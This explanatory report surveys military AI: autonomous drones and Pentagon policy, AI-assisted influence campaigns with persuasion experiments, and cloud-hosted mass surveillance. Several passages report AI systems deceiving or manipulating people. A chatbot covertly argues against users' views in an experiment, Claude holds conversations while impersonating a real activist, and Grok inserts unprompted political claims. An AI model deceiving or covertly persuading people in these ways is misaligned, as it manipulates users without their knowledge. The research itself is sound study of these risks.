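Most small drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and an enemy can jam that link. It also often fails near the target, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres every second, so even a short interruption can make it miss.

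This is the main military reason for edge deployment, which means running a model on the device itself instead of in a data centre. A drone can carry only a small, light computer with limited power. Frontier models need far more computing power, so the drone has to use a much smaller model, typically one trained only to recognise and follow certain objects. Such a model can't make legal judgements, such as weighing the value of destroying a truck against the lives of people standing beside it.

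Keeping a large model in the cloud, rather than on the weapon, is only a partial safeguard because the model can still plan the attack. Before launch, it could turn a commander's order into search areas, routes and target types for 50 drones, and it could reassign the drones later whenever they had a working link to it. The drones' own software would recognise the targets and fire. The AI company could truthfully say that its model had never run on a weapon or fired one, even if the model had chosen a search area full of civilians.

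### How far autonomy has gone in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have used more small drones than any armies before them, and they heavily jam each other's signals. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, failed to reach their targets. The failure rate depended on the part of the front and the pilot's skill.

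Both sides have responded by automating the end of the flight. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half, a large benefit to an army short of both drones and trained pilots.

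The figures are rough because they come from people involved in the war rather than from a controlled trial. Pilots may also save the better drones for easier targets. More importantly, the figures measure how often a drone hits the object it is chasing, not how often that object was the right target. With this kind of guidance the pilot chooses the target, so a high hit rate is poor evidence that software could choose equally well.

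In June 2025 Ukraine used similar technology in Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens and that software could adjust a drone's path if the drone lost contact. The drones were semi-autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition.

The V2U seems to go further: Ukrainian intelligence says Russia began using it in February 2025 and that it can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. But Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, and a captured drone is better evidence of what it can do than of what its users allowed it to do. The public evidence suggests that automated guidance is common in this war and that automated choice of targets is much rarer.

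Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre for many kilometres, which keeps the pilot in control without radio. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to adopt autonomy.

### The $100 million drone-swarm challenge

In January 2026 the Pentagon began a $100 million prize competition for a system that could convert a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions to coordinate swarms of drones.

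Google withdrew on 11 February. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google continued its other military work.

Other AI companies were willing to take part. Bloomberg reported in February that SpaceX and xAI were competing, and that OpenAI was supporting an entry by Applied Intuition, a maker of software for self-driving vehicles. OpenAI's part was reportedly limited to translating spoken commands into instructions. These reports cover the early stage of the contest and don't establish which companies stayed to the end.

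Bloomberg reported in March that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, which the Pentagon did not choose. Under the proposal, Claude would have coordinated the drones without selecting targets or deciding to fire, and people would have been able to stop the system. The company was willing to help control a swarm but refused to let its model power fully autonomous weapons. That distinction is reasonable up to a point, but it depends on what the drones' other software does after receiving Claude's instructions.

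### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) traces part of the confusion to Human Rights Watch, which described the original 2012 version as a moratorium. Some Pentagon leaders made a similar mistake and treated the directive's extra review as a barrier to developing such weapons.

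The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that a commander can exercise human judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by studying an area and deciding to send in a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

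The directive requires developers to test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy that adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions. Operators must have training and clear controls for switching it on and off.

Many autonomous weapons also need two approvals, one before formal development and one before use, each from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the software, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

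Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones by attacking objects rather than people, and autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", though Congress must now be notified of each waiver. The directive does not apply to cyber operations or mines.

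Pentagon officials can avoid the senior review by classifying a drone as semi-autonomous, and outsiders can rarely check the classification. By 2019 no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the review, and Kahn had seen no evidence by 2023 that this had changed. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not said publicly whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

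The Pentagon doesn't always follow its broader AI rules closely either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials acknowledged gaps between the guidelines and some AI projects, including weapons.

### The revision that was due in September

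On 5 June 2026, in memorandum NSPM-11, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The White House asked for the update to respect the chain of command and keep pace with AI but did not say which safeguards should change.

The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the policy. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without announcing it, since the law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but not the public.

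A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into attacking an ally's people, so that the ally would close its bases to US forces. An enemy that had studied the weapon's software might find that easier than attacking the bases.

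Congress may settle some of these questions. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the review process law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow human intervention and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Yet it urges the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons, and it gives much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

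The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The current directive does not clearly cover a cloud model that plans an attack for other software to carry out, and the extension would address that case.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rules remained unsettled, the Pentagon reorganised its forces to use more drones. In July 2026 Hegseth put unmanned weapons under a single manager who reports directly to Pentagon leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He argued that the military's buying process could not keep up with changes on the battlefield (Oliverio,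 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

The command does not fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission emphasises building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. The word "autonomous" in its name covers many drones that a person would still control.

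### Would autonomous weapons make war better or worse?

In February 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he thought such weapons might eventually be vital for defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that no frontier model was publicly known to be part of a fully autonomous weapon. Older automated systems have failed even under human supervision. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system misidentified the British plane as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

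The US government replied to such concerns in a 2018 paper, arguing that automated targeting could make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. This is plausible for a missile that has to hit a ship in open water. Among civilians, a weapon must also recognise the right target, and the high hit rates from Ukraine are not evidence that it can. Soldiers make terrible mistakes too, so a weapon need not be perfect to be an improvement. But thousands of drones with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a tired or frightened soldier's mistake usually affects one unit.

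Accountability is a separate problem, because even a reliable weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people. A war-crimes prosecutor generally has to prove intent or knowledge, but the commander may not have foreseen the mistake, and the programmer may not have known where the weapon would be used. Supporters reply that the commander who chose to use the weapon is still responsible, and that the state is answerable for what its forces do. That argument works for a commander who sends an untested drone into a crowded town, but it is less convincing when the commander followed every rule and the software failed in a new way. The records that the Senate draft requires would at least help investigators tell these cases apart.

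Autonomous weapons can put fewer soldiers at risk, which is among the strongest arguments for them, especially for a country defending itself against a larger army. Critics worry that a government may find it easier to start a war if few of its own people will die. This worry has some support, since the United States used remotely piloted drones for years in countries where it was reluctant to send many troops. Which effect matters more probably depends on who has the weapons and why they are fighting.

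Perhaps the most serious objection is that autonomous weapons could let a leader use force without soldiers' consent. In August 1991 members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A leader who used drones instead would still need people to maintain and launch them, but far fewer people, who might be easier to select for loyalty. Soldiers' consent is an unreliable protection, since soldiers have carried out many massacres, but it has sometimes been the last one. Greater precision does not answer this objection, and a weapon that worked perfectly would make the danger worse. Directive 3000.09 would not help much, because it binds only the Defense Department, which can rewrite it.

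Senior US officials have said that rivals' programmes may compel the United States to develop such weapons. The V2U makes this concern more than hypothetical. But a rival's autonomous drones are a reason to build defences against them, which may or may not include similar drones. Fast automatic guns that shoot down incoming drones pose much less danger to civilians than weapons that search a city for people.

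### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state, when it studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member but conducts its own reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before use.

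Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a regular procedure. The reviews can still stop or change a bad weapon if lawyers take part early and have good test results.

AI makes those results harder to interpret. A drone that recognises tanks reliably in a desert may fail in a snowy town, so lawyers need to know where commanders will use it. Retraining can change the drone's behaviour without altering anything visible. Armies at war may want to update the software every week, and the Pentagon's directive requires that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct its mistakes. A full legal review each week would be impractical, but a state could limit what an update may change and repeat the review when an update exceeds those limits.

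### Treaty talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They still have not agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding agreement by 2026.

A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without an agreement to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through, 98 states supported such an instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. But the convention under review works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept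 the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

A treaty would be hard to verify even if every country wanted one, because a semi-autonomous drone may differ from an autonomous one only in a software setting that its owner can change in minutes. A ban on weapons that hunt people would face the same problem, though investigators could sometimes use wreckage and stored records to learn what a drone had done.

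The supporters could negotiate elsewhere without Russia's agreement, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty because they wanted the option of using mines to defend themselves. Governments that feel equally threatened might treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way.

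## Influence campaigns

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does, often while hiding who is behind it. In a war, one side may use a campaign to persuade enemy soldiers to desert, foreign voters to oppose military aid, or its own people to keep fighting. Armies did this with leaflets and radio stations long before AI.

AI models have made the messages in influence campaigns much cheaper to write. It is harder to tell whether they have made the campaigns more effective, because a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats reaching people and persuading them as separate steps when estimating the cost of an AI campaign. Most persuasion experiments measure only persuasion, since the researchers pay people to read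 or reply.

### The parts of a campaign

Someone running an influence campaign has to choose an audience, produce messages, run false accounts, distribute the material and measure the effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used Claude for some or all of this work before the company banned them.

A campaign can use models to choose its audience by location, age or political opinion, especially if it has personal data bought in bulk. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform that profiled Malaysian voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. But tailored messages may work less well than their sellers suggest. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that they persuade people much better than a single generic message.

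The most obvious use of models in influence campaigns is producing messages. One person in Bangladesh used a custom program to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for rural viewers. Three Iranian operations worked in six languages and planned to cover 20. A model that can write in an enemy's language would be very useful to a military with few native speakers of it.

Models can also make false accounts more convincing. The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 such accounts. A network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they weren't talking to him.

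Distribution is usually the hardest part of an influence campaign. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic found attracted little attention. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic did better because he had a radio station. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI did not solve the problem of distribution, according to KQED. A company that owns a social network can help a campaign reach people far more than a company that makes only models.

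Campaigns often measure their effects badly. The Malaysian platform's dashboard counted views and likes that its own fake accounts had generated, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Staff may also exaggerate their success to their bosses. A platform owner could measure effects much more accurately by showing a message to some users at random and comparing their later behaviour with everyone else's.

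### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with unusually persuasive people. The four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The most skilled human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

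| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. Before their second attempt, they had about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group.

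The models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Models held to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Lying may therefore do little to make a propagandist less persuasive, at least within one conversation.

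In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these gains faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier experiment in which 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A campaign seeking lasting support would probably have to keep talking to people.

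### Eight weeks of covert argument

In ordinary life, people can ignore a chatbot that brings up politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

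Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's views vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. This second comparison is better known and shows a larger gap. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which could explain part of the difference.

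This suggests that slipping arguments into unrelated conversations would be a slow way for a wartime campaign to change minds. A model would probably have more influence over people who wanted to talk, such as undecided voters in an allied country.

Neither experiment tested people who were under attack, had lost access to independent news or were hearing from hundreds of accounts that seemed to agree. Both measured opinions about policy, but some wartime lies can do harm without changing those opinions. A false report that the government has fled could make soldiers abandon a position even if they believed it for only an hour and their political views stayed the same. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

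### Documented state campaigns

The United States has run some of the best-documented covert campaigns. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to spread doubt about China's Sinovac vaccine, according to a Reuters investigation that Interaksyon republished as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). The Pentagon overrode strong objections from senior US diplomats in the region, according to an extract published by Transform Defence (2024). Democracy Now! reports that the campaign also attacked Chinese masks and test kits, and quotes a senior officer involved: "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

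The campaign's audience was civilians in the Philippines, a US ally, during a pandemic. Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of it. It ran before ChatGPT existed, so it is better evidence of what a government may be willing to do than of what AI adds.

In 2022 Meta and Twitter removed a network of accounts that had promoted US interests in regions including the Middle East and Central Asia. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that most posts received only a handful of likes or shares. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later said that people associated with the US military were behind the accounts on its services.

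In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University drew attention to internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents described a system that profiles people and uses AI personas to send them tailored propaganda, and showed that the company had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling. Documents like these can show what a company hoped to sell, but they are weaker evidence of whether it worked.

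OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The refusal seems to have hindered the operators very little. Their wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models that they ran on their own computers.

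Russian operators have tried to gain credibility by working through expert organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed expert community in Israel that published an index of national sovereignty favourable to Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the community's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another Russian group set up a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for.

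During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, an Iranian operator linked to a state propaganda body used Claude to write messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guard spokesperson. Anthropic reports that the operator's network also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including CSIS and RAND. Fake videos may reach far more people than such texts. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos together had more than 100 million views. But people also post such videos for money or attention, so a large audience does not prove that a video is part of a state campaign.

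### How many people the campaigns reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. In Category 1, material stays within one community on one platform. In Category 4, it has spread to the mainstream media. In Category 5, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and Category 6 involves a policy response or a call for violence.

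Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it described. Seven were in Category 3 or below, and the eighth, the radio campaign in the Central African Republic, was in Category 4. The company did not rate the ninth, in which people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, but it noted that operations reached their largest genuine audiences through established broadcasters.

OpenAI has also found that most campaigns reached small audiences. None of the YouTube videos it identified from the campaign against Takaichi had more than four views. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread of a Chinese campaign against American data centres beyond the operation's own activity. Google reported in January 2025 that influence operators used its Gemini model for research, translation and writing, and that this made them more productive but gave them no new capabilities.

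OpenAI put the Latin American operation in Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russians behind it mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They seem to have gained their audience more through journalists and local staff than through AI-written text. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines.

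These reports probably understate the danger. They cover only operations the companies caught, and Anthropic says it often sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. A low rating may therefore mean the operation was weak or that the company stopped it early. More skilled operators may also be harder to catch.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over into the real world. This fits the evidence on reach, but a campaign that changed a few thousand votes in one district would be very hard to detect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuading people with reasons they can inspect from manipulating them by deception. Most of the state campaigns above deceived people about who was speaking, and the chatbot experiments were not designed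 to measure that kind of deception.

### When one company owns the model and the platform

A company that owns a popular platform or AI assistant can run an influence campaign without false accounts, by changing which posts users see first or how the assistant answers questions about a war. Google has a search engine, YouTube and Gemini. Meta has Facebook, Instagram and its own AI assistant, and X and Grok belong to the same corporate group. Such companies already have the audience that covert operators struggle to find, and outsiders would have no network of suspicious accounts to investigate.

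Platforms have openly changed what users see and what they may post during wartime. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Meta demoted posts from Russian state media worldwide and temporarily let users in some countries call for violence against Russian soldiers. Many people in Ukraine and allied countries approved of such measures, but a platform could use the same controls to favour any government.

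Experiments have produced different results on how much the ranking of posts in a feed affects opinion. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days. Changing how many hostile political posts people saw shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on their political attitudes. Neither study tested the effect of a platform's owner deliberately hiding news of a military defeat.

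*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that assistants moved opinion when researchers explicitly told the assistants to argue for one side, but that their usual political leanings had no measurable effect. The eight-week experiment, the closest test of what a dishonest owner could do, found a shift of one point. That is small for each person, but if it held across 100 million users, about a million would change their answer. An owner could also have the assistant leave out facts or choose slanted sources, which might work better than arguing.

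Crude changes to an AI assistant's answers are easy to notice. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users spotted it within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. A subtler change that affected only questions about one battle, or only users in one country, could go unnoticed for much longer. Researchers can ask an assistant the same questions every day and compare the answers, but this works less well if the answers depend on who is asking.

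### Deceiving soldiers and deceiving civilians

The law of war permits many forms of deception against an enemy force. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used fake radio traffic and dummy equipment to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais. A military today could lawfully use an AI model to write radio messages for an imaginary division.

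The main exception is perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection. Soldiers may not pretend to surrender and then open fire. Using an AI-generated voice to impersonate a Red Cross worker and lure soldiers into an ambush would also be perfidy.

The law of war has no general ban on lying to civilians. But it prohibits threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise them, and an occupying power may not use propaganda to recruit people into its forces. Armies must also take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. A false evacuation message that sent families towards an artillery barrage could break that rule even if its author only wanted to clear a road.

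A message meant for soldiers can easily reach civilians, since both use the same apps. The law of war may not apply at all to deception outside an armed conflict, and it did not apply to the vaccine campaign in the Philippines. Companies' usage policies often ban disinformation more broadly than the law of war does, so a company that follows only the law would allow considerably more.

### Detection, labels and account removal

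Investigators usually find a campaign through its behaviour rather than its writing style. Anthropic connected the French agency's news sites partly because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other and used the same hosting. AI companies can see a campaign being prepared, while social networks see its accounts and audience, so they often need to share information. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

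Banned operators can move to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had disrupted to someone OpenAI had banned the year before. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't have to worry about a ban, but social networks can still remove their accounts. The operator behind the campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days.

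Companies can also limit what their models will write. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model. Several models could strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them, but telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. These limits work only while the customer cannot change the instructions or replace the model.

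Labels that identify AI-made content may have limited benefits. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make messages less persuasive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the messages came from AI. Labels can still help with fake photographs and videos, because knowing that a machine made the image undermines the claim that the event happened.

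They would have helped little against the Russian research centre, where unwitting employees wrote much of what it published themselves. The centre's readers needed to know who was paying for it. Some platforms have labelled state-controlled media for this reason, though Twitter dropped its labels in 2023. A covert campaign hides its sponsor, so someone has to investigate before a platform can apply such a label.

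### Do companies apply the same rules to their own government?

The 2022 removals show that American companies can act against accounts linked to the US military. They have also acted against campaigns from friendly countries. OpenAI and Meta banned the Israeli company Stoic in 2024, and Anthropic removed an account that it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner.

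Social media companies have a mixed record of limiting military influence campaigns. Reuters reported that Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 about its fake accounts, including those posting about Covid. The military asked Facebook to leave the accounts up, saying it used many of them for counterterrorism, and some stayed active. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Twitter had earlier given special protection to accounts run by US Central Command, some of which later concealed their links to the military.

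Anthropic attributed none of the nine operations it reported to the US government, and the cases OpenAI published in June, August and October 2026 concerned China, Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes the company's task as disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to misuse AI. That description would not obviously cover a campaign by an elected government.

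The absence of American cases does not prove bias. The US military may have run fewer campaigns through commercial accounts, or it may have used contractors, open-weight models or classified networks that the companies cannot monitor. But OpenAI sells to the Pentagon, so reporting a US military campaign would mean exposing a customer. Outside researchers could check for favouritism if companies gave them data on every suspected state campaign, including those they decided not to remove. Such checks have become harder since 2022. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to track posts, and Stanford greatly reduced its Internet Observatory.

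## Cloud services, stored data and satellite links

Besides advanced AI models, armies rent storage, search software, translation, computing power and communications from technology companies, as banks and airlines do. Storage lets an intelligence agency keep material it would otherwise have to delete, and search and translation let its staff use that material. Rented processors can run targeting software that the cloud company has never seen. Satellite links carry orders and drone video to places where the phone network has stopped working.

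Surveillance often uses AI, but it may be a fairly ordinary kind that turns speech into text or matches faces. AI and cheap storage have together made it practical to watch a whole population instead of a list of suspects.

### From phone calls to a record of a population

An agency that wants such a record first copies calls and text messages from the phone network, along with the phone numbers, the time, and the mast each phone used. The masts give a rough history of where people go. The agency can get more precise locations from data brokers, companies that collect information from phone apps and sell it. A 2022 report to the US director of national intelligence warned that commercial data covered nearly everyone and included details that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. American agencies can often buy this data without a court order, which is one reason AI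 companies and the Pentagon have argued over contract wording on domestic surveillance.

Software then turns the recordings into text, translates them if necessary, and links each phone number to a name, an address, a photograph and the people its owner calls most. Removing names from location data does little to prevent identification. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

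An officer can search the finished record by name, place or phrase, or have software rate people by how dangerous they seem. A language model could also summarise a year of someone's calls, or list everyone who visited a certain street and later mentioned a weapon.

In July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held Israeli military data equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Listening to that much audio once would take 100,000 people a year, at 2,000 hours each, which is more people than any agency could employ for the task.

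The software makes mistakes that are hard to notice in a large archive. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the English recordings they tested. A bad phone line and an Arabic dialect would probably make Whisper less reliable. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP in 2025 that the only incriminating evidence in some people's files in Gaza was a spreadsheet that turned out to be a list of about 1,000 students taking exams.

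### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

Unit 8200 is Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported on 6 August 2025 that the unit was keeping a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

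Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, championed the project. A wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, had convinced him that watching suspects was not enough. One officer described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. After Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, engineers from Microsoft and the unit built a separate area within Azure that could hold the calls of millions of people. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

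Attacks like those of 2015 would be hard to predict even with very good software, because so few people commit them. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of five million are planning an attack, and a program classifies 99% of both attackers and everyone else correctly. It would flag 990 attackers and about 50,000 other people, so only about one in 50 flagged people would be an attacker.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the archive had been used to help plan airstrikes in Gaza. According to Fortune, AP had reported earlier in 2025 that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good reason, it searched the archive for an excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses*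 (2025) also cites reports of blackmail.

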